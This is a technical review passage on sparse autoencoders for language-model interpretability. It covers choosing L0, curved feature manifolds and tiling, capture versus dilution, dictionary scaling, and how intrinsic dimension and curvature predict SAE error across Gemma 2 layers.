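Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested what happens when this choice is wrong. They made artificial activations from 50 orthogonal features in 100 dimensions, with 11 features active on average, and trained SAEs with three different values of L0:

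- At 11, the SAE learned the true features.
- At 5, every latent was affected, and latents mixed together features that tend to occur together.
- At 18, many latents were still correct, but others were mixtures.

Better optimisation wouldn't have fixed the SAE with an L0 of 5, because its mean squared error (2.73) was already lower than that of an SAE with the true directions and the same L0 (4.88). In a smaller test with two active features on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it from that solution towards mixtures.

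Nobody knows the correct L0 for a real model, but the overlap between latents may indicate it. Latents that mix the same features point in more similar directions, so the average overlap between pairs of latents should be lowest near the correct L0. In the toy model, the minimum was at 11. In SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Performance on more than 100 classification tasks, using only a few latents for each, also peaked near 200. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the overlap was lowest at about 200 for one type of SAE and between 250 and 300 for another.

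Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in use have too low an L0. If so, correcting it widens the gap between the number of active features and the measured dimension. Zaher and colleagues report an intrinsic dimension of 15 to 26 for six layers of Gemma 2 2B, including layers 5 and 12. An L0 of 200 at those two layers would be about eight to thirteen times as large.

The number of features active in the model may not be 200. For layer 5 of Gemma, the overlap hardly changed over a wide range of L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say their measure is better at ruling out values that are clearly too low than at finding an exact optimum. They also suspect that an L0 of 750 at layer 12 is too high for some latents and too low for others, in which case no single value would be right for the whole dictionary. Their toy features are also single directions. If a model's features are curved,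 the best L0 may partly reflect how many directions it takes to approximate them.

Even a well-chosen L0 doesn't guarantee that an SAE finds the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a larger toy experiment with 3,200 features and SAE settings matched to the data. Three of the four types of SAE recovered almost none of the features, although they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK, the type that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso mainly used, was one of these three and recovered 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth type, TopK, which keeps exactly $k$ latents active on every token, recovered 99.9%.

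Lu and colleagues describe the opposite error, in which training can leave many more entries active than necessary because penalties that are easy to optimise only approximate the number of active entries. They report that their alternative reconstructs language-model activations at least as well with fewer active entries. This is compatible with *Sparse but Wrong* because the two papers have different goals. Lu and colleagues want the shortest code from which a flexible decoder can rebuild the activation, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso want each latent to match one feature direction, which may take a longer code.

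L0 also depends on the size of the dictionary. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes the extreme case of an infinitely large dictionary with a latent pointing towards every possible activation. Each activation would then need only one latent, whatever the intrinsic dimension. Zaher and colleagues instead trained SAEs with exactly 32 active latents on artificial manifolds with between 4 and 16 dimensions. The SAEs reconstructed the flat manifolds almost perfectly, with two to eight times as many active latents as dimensions. An L0 above the intrinsic dimension therefore does not by itself mean that either measurement is wrong.

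### A test with known active features

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by running TwoNN on data for which they know the active features. *Density Estimation on Rectifiable Sets* (2025) describes a suitable synthetic dataset. Each point has three non-zero coordinates, chosen at random out of 5, 10 or 50, with values drawn from a normal distribution. The true dimension is three in every case. With 5 coordinates there are 10 possible sets of non-zero coordinates, or supports, so a sample of 10,000 has about 1,000 points on each. With 50 coordinates there are 19,600 supports and an average of about half a point on each. The paper uses these data to estimate density, but running TwoNN on them would show how far its dimension estimate departs from three as supports begin to outnumber points.

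For a language model, the equivalent test would run TwoNN on an SAE's reconstructions and on the original activations of the same tokens. Every reconstruction is a sum of known directions with known strengths. If the estimate were about 20 for both, even with an L0 of 107, the low dimension would be present in the latents and wouldn't depend on anything the SAE had missed. If the estimate were much higher for the reconstructions, the SAE would be adding variation that the model's activations don't have.

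Researchers could then change one thing at a time:

| Possible explanation | Experiment on the reconstructions | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours have different supports | Use a much larger sample | The estimate changes as neighbours share more latents |
| Strengths depend on one another | Shuffle each latent's strengths among the tokens on which it is active | The estimate rises sharply |
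| L0 mainly reflects the SAE's settings | Use SAEs with L0 from 20 to 300 on the same tokens | The estimate hardly changes |
| The measurements use different tokens | Compare last tokens with tokens from every position | The estimate is close to L0 for tokens from every position |

One could also set each active latent's strength to that latent's average. If this hardly changed the estimate, TwoNN would mostly be measuring differences in which latents are active rather than in how strongly they are active.

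Nobody appears to have published this test for a language model. The closest work is *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which compares activations with the SAE's latent strengths rather than with its reconstructions. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B prompts about months, weekdays and chemical elements. They clustered the activations and the latent strengths separately, then estimated the intrinsic dimension within each cluster.

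The average dimension was between 2.6 and 3.8 for the activations and between 2.6 and 4.2 for the latent strengths. It was higher for the latent strengths in eight of the nine combinations of model and concept in the paper's table, though the count given in the text is seven. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, it rose from 2.8 to 3.0 for months and from 3.8 to 4.2 for weekdays. If dozens of strengths varied freely within a cluster, the rise would probably be much larger.

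This is some evidence that the strengths depend on one another, but the method used would probably have hidden a large rise in dimension. Before clustering, they reduced both sets of data to 50 dimensions with UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together. No estimate could therefore have reflected 100 independent strengths. Some clusters may also have had as few as ten points, too few to detect even ten dimensions reliably.

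## How one curved structure can appear as many features

A dictionary can be large because the model has many separate features, as in the 1,000-feature example, or because a single feature is curved. Suppose a model represents the time of day as a position on a circle. The circle is a feature manifold, a curved set of vectors that represents one continuously varying property. An SAE can only add up fixed directions, but it can describe the circle by using a different latent for each short stretch. The dictionary then contains latents for early morning, late morning, noon and so on, although the model represents time of day as one feature.

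The number of such pieces grows quickly with dimension. Cutting a ten-dimensional cube into four along every axis gives $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576, cells, which is also the number of latents in the largest Gemma Scope dictionaries. In principle, every latent in a dictionary of that size could describe a small region of the same ten-dimensional manifold. The real dictionaries don't work this way, because each point would then need only one latent or a few, whereas the largest dictionary for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B has an average of 107 active per token. But curved features could still account for many of the latents, and the dictionary would then represent fewer features than it has latents.

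### Two ways to describe a circle

Four latents, pointing right, left, up and down, can perfectly reconstruct every point on a circle of radius one centered at zero. Almost every point needs two of them, one horizontal and one vertical.

The alternative is to space $N$ latents evenly around the circle and activate only the nearest one. If a point lies at an angle $\varphi$ from the nearest direction, the best reconstruction along that direction leaves a squared error of $\sin^2\varphi$. The average over the whole circle is

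$$\frac12 - \frac{N}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{N},$$

which is 0.18 for four latents, 0.05 for eight and 0.006 for 24.

If an SAE's loss includes a penalty of $\lambda$ for each active latent, the loss is $2\lambda$ with the first method and $\lambda$ plus the error with the second. At $\lambda = 0.1$, six latents are enough to give the second method the lower loss, and each additional latent lowers it a little further. The penalty applies only to active latents, so it doesn't discourage the SAE from learning many narrow ones.

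The advantage grows if the curve bends through more dimensions. If a curve spans 100 dimensions, describing a point on it by its coordinates along those axes takes about 100 active latents. Describing the point by its position on a short stretch of the curve still takes only one or two, because the stretch is nearly straight. A curve can therefore have an intrinsic dimension of one, a high linear dimension and as many latents as the dictionary has room for.

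### From image patches to days of the week

Before SAEs were applied to language models, Chen, Paiton and Olshausen (2018) applied this idea to dictionaries learned from natural images in *The Sparse Manifold Transform*. Most elements of such a dictionary look like short edges, each described by its horizontal position, vertical position, orientation and size. Chen and colleagues treat these four numbers as coordinates on a four-dimensional manifold and the elements as landmarks scattered over it. An edge in an image usually falls between landmarks, so several neighbouring elements become active and their mixture approximates it. In one of their illustrations, eight active elements represent three underlying components.

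They also argue that an image patch can contain several edges that move independently, so it is several points on the same manifold at once rather than a single point on a manifold of fixed dimension. The number of points can change from patch to patch. This already combines the two ways of getting many dictionary entries from few dimensions, because only a few components are present in any patch and each component is a position on a continuous manifold. However, they assume that the learned elements sample a smooth manifold, and they make their case only for images.

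Engels, Michaud and colleagues looked for curved features in language models in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). They first had to distinguish a true two-dimensional feature from two one-dimensional features plotted together. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into statistically independent parts, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, such as different breeds of dog. A circle is irreducible because knowing one coordinate narrows the other to two values, and both coordinates are usually non-zero.

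They expected an SAE to cover such a feature with many similar latents, because a two-latent description would need both latents active at once. They therefore grouped latents with similar directions and examined what each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. These ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively, among 1,000 groups on a score for irreducibility. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

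Engels and colleagues tested whether language models use the circles to solve problems such as finding the day two days after Monday. Llama 3 8B solved 29 of the 49 weekday problems and 143 of the 144 month problems, and Mistral 7B solved 31 and 125. The researchers then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of it with an average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. So the position on the circle carries most of the information these two models use for the task. GPT-2 also has the circles but solved only 8 weekday problems and 10 month problems, about as many as guessing would, so finding a circle does not by itself show that a model computes with it.

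A ring of seven weekdays could be one continuous feature or seven directions arranged in a circle. Most of the plots fit either reading, because the days are bunched at seven separate points. To test for continuity, Engels and colleagues used phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". In layer 30 of Mistral 7B, the early version lay nearer to Sunday and the late version nearer to Tuesday. This supports the continuous reading, although the evidence is a plot of a few phrases. The researchers found few other interpretable features of this kind, and couldn't tell whether few exist or their method missed them.

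### Counting characters in a line

The most detailed example comes from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how the model determines when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model receives only tokens, so it has to compute how many characters the current line contains, how long the earlier lines were, and whether the next word will fit. The researchers used ordinary prose rewrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

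They began with a dictionary of ten million latents from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once. Ten latents tracked the number of characters in the current line. For example, one was active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. The ranges widened as the count rose, and they overlapped, so two latents were active at most counts.

They then averaged the activations after layer 2 separately for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lay along a twisting curve, and six principal components captured 95% of their variance. Averaging by count guarantees that one number can label each average, so the one-dimensional result isn't a discovery in itself. But averaging doesn't guarantee that the curve is smooth, that it fits in six dimensions, or that the model uses it.

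Gurnee and colleagues tested the last point by editing the model's activations. In a prompt whose final line had 42 characters, they replaced the average for 42 with the average for another count, changing only those six dimensions. This changed whether the model broke the line. Deleting the six dimensions sharply worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break.

The curve bends as a compromise between range, spacing and number of dimensions. Along a single straight line, 150 counts would need either a very large range of values or very small gaps between neighbours. Giving every count its own orthogonal direction would use 150 dimensions. A curve that winds through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable, but counts far apart on it can end up with slightly similar vectors, which causes some interference.

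The bending also helps some attention heads compare the current count with the line width, which they do by taking an inner product. If both numbers lay on straight lines, the inner product would be proportional to the product of the two numbers, so it would not peak where they match. With curves, a head can rotate one relative to the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The inner product then peaks when the line is nearly full.

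Everyone who wants to count what the model represents here has to choose what to count:

| What one counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Coordinates along the curve | 1 |
| Principal components for 95% of the variance | 6 |
| Latents in the dictionary | 10 |
| Character counts | 150 |

Gurnee and colleagues accept that the activations can be described either by the ten latents or as a curve. Reconstructing the activations from the ten latents alone gives almost the same curve, with slight kinks near the latents' directions. The strengths of the ten latents and the position on the curve therefore determine each other.

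The researchers also needed both descriptions in practice. They first tried to study the task with only probes and interventions, but made little progress because they didn't know which quantities to look for. They identified those quantities from the latents. Once they had the curves, they could describe an attention head's work as one rotation instead of a long list of interactions between pairs of latents. They call the extra complexity of the latent description a "complexity tax". For the parts of the task that depend on meaning, such as choosing the next word, they had no geometric description and used only latents. The evidence that both descriptions work is therefore strongest for quantities that researchers already know how to measure.

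The curve adds slightly more to the intrinsic dimension than the table shows. Gurnee and colleagues point out that every feature also has a magnitude, so a curved feature includes all scaled copies of its curve, down to zero. This makes the character-count feature a two-dimensional surface. About two latents are active on it at a time, so its L0 and intrinsic dimension are nearly equal. The feature makes the dictionary larger but does not contribute to the gap between an L0 of 107 and a measured dimension of 15 to 26.

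### Adding curved features together

An activation usually contains many features at once, and Bhalla and colleagues describe how curved ones combine. Let $\mathcal M_1, \dots, \mathcal M_n$ be manifolds, one per feature, and let $S$ be the small set of features active on a given token. An additive mixture of manifolds has activations of the form

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i), \qquad m_i \in \mathcal M_i,$$

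where $f_i$ places the $i$-th manifold in the space of activations. In words, choose one point on each active manifold and add the resulting vectors. If a manifold is a straight ray from zero, choosing a point on it means choosing a strength, and the vector is that strength times a fixed direction. If all of them are rays, the formula becomes the sum of directions in ordinary superposition.

Each manifold has an intrinsic dimension $d_i$ and an embedding dimension $k_i$, which here means the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains it. A circle has $d_i = 1$ and $k_i = 2$, and the averaged character-count curve has $d_i = 1$ and $k_i \approx 6$. In this setting, superposition means that the embedding dimensions of all the manifolds sum to more than $d$.

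An SAE captures a manifold if one fixed group of latents, no larger than the manifold's embedding dimension, reconstructs every point on it to a given accuracy. The alternative is tiling, in which different latents cover different regions of the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms of tiling, shattering and dilution.

| | Latents for the whole manifold | Active at one point | Which latents fire together |
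|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | about $k_i$ | about $k_i$ | all of them |
| Shattering | many more than $k_i$ | one or a few | hardly any |
| Dilution | many more than $k_i$ | several, partly redundant | overlapping groups |

Capture and shattering also affect L0 differently. Each active manifold adds $d_i$ to the intrinsic dimension. Under capture it adds about $k_i$ to L0, so strongly bent features would make L0 several times larger than the intrinsic dimension. Under shattering it adds only one or two, however much the manifold bends, so L0 could fall below the intrinsic dimension. Shattering can therefore explain why dictionaries are so large but not why so many latents are active at once, while dilution could explain both.

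### When capture is possible

Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture works under a condition on how much the dictionary's directions overlap. Let $\mu$ be the largest inner product, ignoring sign, between any two different directions of length one in the dictionary. Suppose that $k$ of the directions span exactly the flat space containing the manifold, and that the SAE's reconstruction error is small. If

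$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k-1},$$

an idealised procedure that picks latents one at a time captures the manifold, with an error proportional to that of the SAE.

The condition comes from comparing inner products. Suppose a point is a sum of the $k$ directions, and the largest strength is $a$. Its inner product with the strongest latent's direction is at least $a - (k-1)\mu a$, since each of the other directions can cancel at most $\mu a$. Its inner product with a latent outside the group is at most $k\mu a$. The procedure therefore picks a latent from the right group whenever $1-(k-1)\mu > k\mu$, which rearranges to the condition.

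The overlap has to stay below one third for a circle, and below 0.09 for a feature with an embedding dimension of six, like the character count. Six or more latents spaced evenly around a circle break this condition, because neighbouring directions overlap by at least one half.

The theorem covers one manifold at a time, and extending it to whole activations is hard. With 107 active directions, the same condition would require $\mu$ to be below 0.0047. But any 1,048,576 directions in 2,304 dimensions must include a pair that overlaps by at least about 0.02, so no dictionary of that size could meet the condition. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for dictionaries like those in Gemma Scope, although capture is still possible because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

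Two of its assumptions also favour SAEs. The first is that the right $k$ directions are in the dictionary, whereas the circle calculation suggests that a sparsity penalty can favour a different set. The second is that strengths can be negative. SAE strengths can't be, so capturing a circle around zero perfectly takes at least three latents instead of two.

### Capture and tiling in practice

Bhalla and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial data whose structure they knew. They built 48 manifolds, six versions each of eight shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, and placed them at random in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was a sum of points on four of the manifolds. They then trained SAEs that had 512 latents and kept a fixed number of them active, varying that number from 3 to 25.

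The capture score measures how well a few latents, roughly as many as a manifold's embedding dimension, reconstruct that manifold. The score peaked at about four active latents. Unrelated manifolds shared latents when fewer were active, and several redundant latents fired at each point when many more were.

A peak at four active latents is odd, though. The shapes have an average embedding dimension of about 2.6, so capturing four manifolds at once should take ten or eleven active latents. Four allow only one per manifold, and a handful of latents that fire one at a time can also score fairly well. Another result fits the definition of capture better. Groups of latents that tend to fire together matched the true manifolds most clearly when roughly 8 to 16 latents were active. The test also involves little superposition, because the embedding dimensions of all 48 manifolds add up to about 126,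 just under the 128 available.

They then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents and an L0 of about 64, 128 or 256. To find manifolds in the model, they wrote or collected texts that vary mainly in one property, such as temperature, age, colour, day or year. For each property, they added latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance.

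The reconstructions kept improving well beyond each manifold's embedding dimension before levelling off. On average across properties and types of SAE, no compact group of latents accounted for a manifold, and Bhalla and colleagues conclude that these SAEs are in the dilution regime. Individual latents mostly covered limited regions of the curve and together approximated it piece by piece. When the property was the calendar year, most SAEs had some latents that marked the decade and others that followed the last digit, firing for one year in every ten.

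Part of the excess may have other causes. Latent strengths can't be negative, so even perfect capture of a manifold can take more latents than its embedding dimension, and twice as many if the latents come in opposite pairs. Each manifold's exact contribution to an activation was known in the artificial data, but nobody knows it for Llama. Changing the year in a sentence also changes its digits, so some latents might describe digits, a separate feature. Still, the result held for several kinds of property and five SAE designs, so it is unlikely to come from one unusual SAE.

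Bhalla and colleagues' comparison of SAEs supports the view that the curve is more stable than the latents. The dictionary directions matched poorly between SAEs, but the SAEs agreed closely when latent activity was compared only on points from one manifold. Different dictionaries apparently divide the same curve in different places. If so, the number of pieces depends partly on the dictionary, as it does when "pet" splits into "dog" and "cat", although a smooth curve has no natural places to divide it.

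### How many latents a common manifold takes up

If tiling each manifold took only a dozen latents, a few manifolds would hardly affect the total number of latents. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) asked in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* whether manifolds could use most of the latents in a large dictionary.

They assume that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy orthogonal spaces. Superposition violates the second assumption, as they acknowledge, but together the assumptions turn training into a simple allocation problem. If feature $i$ is active with probability $p_i$ and receives $n_i$ latents, the expected loss is

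$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N,$$

where $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss that remains on that feature and $N$ is the size of the dictionary.

If every feature is either present or absent, one latent reconstructs it and a second does not improve the reconstruction. The best dictionary gives one latent to each of the $N$ most common features, so the number of latents equals the number of features found.

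For manifolds, the loss can keep falling as latents are added. Michaud and colleagues let it fall as $n_i^{-\beta}$, so a small $\beta$ means slow but continuing improvement. They also rank the features by frequency and let the frequency fall as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, so a large $\alpha$ means that rare features are much rarer than common ones. In the best allocation, moving a latent from one feature to another can't reduce the loss. This requires $p_i\,n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$ to be the same for every feature that has latents, which gives

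$$n_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}.$$

If $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, the exponent is between zero and minus one, and the latents spread over more and more features as the dictionary grows. The number of features found stays proportional to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the most common manifolds keep a fixed share of the latents however large the dictionary becomes, and the number of features found grows only as

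$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

For example, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary 64 times larger finds only about 18 times as many features. About a third of all latents go to the most common feature. If finding a feature means giving it at least one latent, a dictionary of a million latents would find roughly 8,000 features.

A single manifold can take up most of an SAE's latents. In a simulation with $\alpha = 0.5$, Michaud and colleagues made the most common feature a manifold with a small $\beta$ and made every other feature either present or absent. With 100 million latents, the simulated SAE found only 3 million features, because about 97 million latents went to that manifold.

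### Why changes in strength may stop the tiling

Whether $\beta$ is small depends on the shape of the manifold. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on one artificial manifold at a time. The SAEs could use dozens of latents on a circle before the loss levelled off. They could use at least 10,000 on spheres with more dimensions, and the loss fell with a $\beta$ of only about 0.05 on spheres with six to eight dimensions.

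These points were all the same distance from zero, as if the feature were always equally strong. When the distance varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension. The SAEs had apparently learned a pair of opposite latents for each axis, like the four latents that describe a circle perfectly. Michaud and colleagues think this is probably the strongest argument against their own concern.

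The geometry suggests why. In the SAEs they used, a latent on a two-dimensional feature fires for every point on one side of a straight line. On a circle, such a line can cut off an arbitrarily short arc. On a ring where the feature's strength (its radius) runs from 0.5 to 2, a line that just touches the inner edge cuts off about 151 degrees of the outer edge. No latent can fire on only a narrow range of angles at every strength, so the latents can't tile the ring in narrow pieces.

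Real features seem to vary in strength. Engels and colleagues found that the main variation within their groups of latents was usually overall intensity, which changed the radius of the circle. They suggest thinking of the whole shape as a cone.

However, varying strength may prevent extensive tiling in some types of SAE but not others. Michaud and colleagues tested ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, which apply a fixed threshold to each latent. A TopK SAE instead ranks the latents and keeps the highest. If the encoder has no bias, doubling the length of an activation doubles all its inner products and leaves the ranking unchanged, so a TopK latent can cover a narrow range of angles at any strength. The plots by Bhalla and colleagues fit this. Around the days of the week, TopK SAEs divided the space by angle, while SAEs trained with a penalty on total strength divided it along straight boundaries.

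### Which case real dictionaries are in

Michaud and colleagues left open whether most latents in real SAEs end up tiling manifolds, because nobody knows the true feature frequencies or the shapes of most manifolds. They tried to estimate $\alpha$ from how often the latents in two Gemma Scope dictionaries fire. When the latents were ranked by frequency, their firing rates fell with exponents of −0.74 and −0.57, from which the paper suggests an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their model is $-(1+\alpha)$, so these slopes would make $\alpha$ negative, which is well inside the harmless case. The slopes can't settle the question, though, because tiling would itself make the decline look gentler by splitting a common manifold among many latents that each fire more rarely.

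Michaud and colleagues also measured how similar each latent in the Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B is to its nearest neighbour, since latents packed along a curve should point in nearly the same direction as their neighbours. The similarities were well above those of random directions, but few were extreme. In some dictionaries, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a similarity above 0.97. In the one dictionary where they examined these latents, every such neighbour was dead, meaning it never fired in 250 million tokens. The live latents in these pairs often fired on single digits or letters, and the researchers wonder whether the SAE had begun to tile a manifold there before some of the latents died.

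This is good evidence against very fine tiling of simple curves, but weaker evidence against such tiling of manifolds with more dimensions, where latents have more room to spread out. Ten thousand latents spaced evenly over a six-dimensional sphere could be up to about 28 degrees from their nearest neighbors, a similarity of only 0.88, and wouldn't stand out in such a check.

Gurnee and colleagues later compared dictionaries of different sizes for Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that their character-count latents covered very similar ranges, so larger dictionaries did not divide the curve more finely. The runaway tiling that Michaud and colleagues feared therefore doesn't seem to occur for this feature. Some splitting of another kind did occur, with separate latents for the same range of counts in lines of different widths. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the ranges are stable because the start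 of the line gives the curve a fixed end. If so, closed curves such as the one for weekdays might behave differently.

The Llama results of Bhalla and colleagues show that SAEs, including types that apply a threshold, often use more latents than a manifold needs. But the results don't show that the excess keeps growing with dictionary size, since the study used only two sizes and mostly reports averages. Moderate tiling that levels off as the dictionary grows would fit both studies. In that case, the latent count would overstate the number of features, but not by the factor of a hundred or more seen in the allocation model's worst cases.

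The stable directions that Peng and colleagues found in embedding models are also compatible with tiling. Tiles can reappear in larger dictionaries because a finer covering of a curve will usually contain a latent close to any latent in a coarser one. A more direct test would be to count the latents that respond to weekdays, months or years in each of the seven Gemma Scope dictionaries of matched L0 for layer 12. If the counts level off while the dictionaries grow 64-fold, the additional latents are not tiling those manifolds.

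## Whether intrinsic dimension and sparse-autoencoder results vary together across layers

Intrinsic dimension and SAE accuracy both vary across layers, and in Gemma 2, SAEs do worse at layers with higher intrinsic dimension. Zaher and colleagues measured the geometry of all 68 layers of the 2B and 9B models and the errors of 844 Gemma Scope SAEs. Increasing the dictionary size reduced error less at layers with higher intrinsic dimension and curvature. This suggests that the two measurements concern related properties of the activations, but the reason for the pattern is hard to determine because several explanations predict it.

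### How the error falls as a dictionary grows

Gao and colleagues proposed a formula for SAE error in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. For a dictionary of $n$ latents with $k$ of them active, the error is

$$L(n,k) = A(k)\,n^{-\alpha(k)} + B(k).$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, and the exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast. The second term is a floor, the error that would remain with $k$ active latents however large the dictionary became. Each of the three functions has two parameters:

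$$A(k) = e^{a_0}k^{\beta_k}, \qquad \alpha(k) = -(\beta_n + \gamma\ln k), \qquad B(k) = e^{\zeta}k^{\eta}.$$

Gao and colleagues found a negative $\gamma$, which means that enlarging the dictionary helps more when more latents are active. They fitted the formula at only one layer, five sixths of the way through a GPT-4 model, where the exponent was 0.181 at $k = 50$. Their results therefore can't show whether the parameters vary with depth.

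Zaher and colleagues extended this to every layer. They measured error as the squared length of $x - \hat x$ divided by the squared length of $x$, and averaged it over tokens after discarding the highest and lowest 5%, because a few extreme tokens would otherwise dominate the average.

The main obstacle was that most Gemma Scope layers have SAEs in only two sizes, 16,000 and 65,000 latents for the 2B model and 16,000 and 128,000 for the 9B model. Two sizes aren't enough to separate the rate of improvement from the floor. Suppose the floor is 0.10, the first term is also 0.10 with the smaller dictionary, and $\alpha$ is 0.4. A dictionary four times larger reduces the first term to 0.057 and the total from 0.200 to 0.157. Fitting those totals without a floor would give an exponent of 0.17, less than half the true value.

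They therefore fitted the formula without a floor at all 68 layers, and with a floor only at the six layers that have enough sizes. In the fits without a floor, a low exponent can mean either slow improvement or a high floor.

### Geometry across 68 layers

They summarised each layer's geometry with four numbers:

- **Intrinsic dimension**, from TwoNN.
- **Multi-scale curvature**, which compares a point's 30 nearest neighbours with its 200 nearest. For each group, they found the share of variance outside the best-fitting flat piece, and took the difference.
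- **Tangent variation**, the amount by which the best-fitting flat piece turns between neighbouring points.
- **Heterogeneity**, the variation in estimated dimension within small neighbourhoods.

The next table shows how much of the variation in the exponent at $k = 50$ each number explains on its own.

| Predictor | Gemma 2 2B, 26 layers | Gemma 2 9B, 42 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | 88% | 81% |
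| Multi-scale curvature | 98% | 93% |
| Tangent variation | 92% | 86% |
| Heterogeneity | 85% | 82% |
| All four together | 99% | 94% |

These relationships are strong, but the four predictors are far from independent. The two curvature measures have a correlation of 0.98, and in the 9B model all four predictors together explain barely more than multi-scale curvature alone. The Gemma data can't show how much intrinsic dimension contributes once curvature is known.

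The exponent differs enough between layers to matter in practice. Across the three layers of the 2B model with the most SAEs, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.23. Quadrupling the dictionary size would remove about 15% of the error at an exponent of 0.12 and about 27% at 0.23.

SAE error matches intrinsic dimension least well near the end of the network. Both peak in the middle layers, as intrinsic dimension does in other models. Intrinsic dimension then declines, while curvature, which rises through the early layers, stays high. SAE error rises sharply again in the last few layers, so high intrinsic dimension can't be the only reason a layer is hard to reconstruct.

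Curvature explained 92% of the variation across the 9B layers with coefficients fitted to the 2B model, close to the 93% possible with coefficients fitted to the 9B model itself. However, the two models belong to the same family, and the same group trained all the SAEs with the same method.

### Depth as a rival explanation

Many properties of a network change smoothly with depth, so two of them can correlate strongly even if they are unrelated. Neighbouring layers have nearly the same exponent, with a correlation of 0.96 in the 2B model and 0.99 in the 9B model. The 68 layers therefore provide much less independent evidence than 68 separate experiments would.

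Zaher and colleagues tested this by dividing each model into four blocks of consecutive layers. They predicted the exponents in one block from the others, leaving out the layer on either side of that block so that they weren't just copying a neighbouring layer's exponent. The table compares predictions from depth with predictions from geometry. An $R^2$ of one means the predictions are perfect, and a negative value means they are worse than using the average exponent for every layer.

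| Predictor | 2B, layers used in fit | 2B, held-out blocks | 9B, layers used in fit | 9B, held-out blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line in depth | 0.47 | −1.05 | 0.40 | −1.81 |
| Cubic curve in depth | 0.93 | −0.29 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Flexible spline in depth | 0.99 | −1.16 | 0.99 | −0.86 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Multi-scale curvature | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
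| Both | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

This test measured the error on Wikipedia text and calculated the exponent directly from two dictionary sizes, so the values for fitted layers differ slightly from those in the previous table.

The geometric measures clearly do better on layers left out of the fit. Intrinsic dimension alone is a modest predictor, but adding it to curvature raises the held-out $R^2$ from 0.59 to 0.83 in the 2B model and from 0.78 to 0.96 in the 9B model. This is the best evidence in the Gemma results that intrinsic dimension adds information that curvature lacks.

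However, curves fitted to layer depth are a weak baseline, since polynomials and splines extrapolate poorly. Predictions from geometry also have the advantage of using a measurement from each held-out layer. A harder test would compare them with predictions from another property measured at every layer. Linear dimension is the obvious choice because it also tends to be higher in the middle layers. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether SAEs do worse where activations have more local dimensions or where they spread over more directions.

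Two further checks allow for the similarity of neighbouring layers. The first shifted the exponents along the network relative to the geometry, and the true alignment fitted better than any shift. The $p$-values were 0.038 and 0.024, the smallest possible with so few layers. The second fitted the exponent with a spline in depth, which left 1–2% of the variation unexplained. Geometry couldn't predict this remainder, but depth couldn't predict what remained after fitting geometry either. Depth and geometry are too closely related for this check to show which better explains the exponent.

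### Why a flat sum misses part of a curved surface

There is a geometric reason to expect both dimension and curvature to matter. Near a point $p$ on a smooth surface of dimension $m$, every other point on the surface has the form

$$x = p + \sum_i u_i t_i + \tfrac12\sum_{i,j}u_iu_j\,c_{ij} + \dots$$

Here the numbers $u_1, \dots, u_m$ are the local coordinates, the vectors $t_i$ are the directions along the surface, and the vectors $c_{ij}$ describe how it bends. Sums of any fixed set of $k$ latents lie in a flat space of at most $k$ dimensions. If that space contains $p$ and all the $t_i$ but none of the $c_{ij}$, the reconstruction misses the bending term, and the error grows with the square of the distance from $p$. On a circle of radius one, the tangent line is off by about 0.005 at a distance of 0.1 and about 0.02 at a distance of 0.2.

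Spare latents could also cover the bending directions, but by the earlier count, the number needed can grow roughly with the square of the surface's dimension. An SAE with 32 active latents has enough for a six-dimensional surface, which needs at most 27, but may not have enough for a seven-dimensional one, which can need 35.

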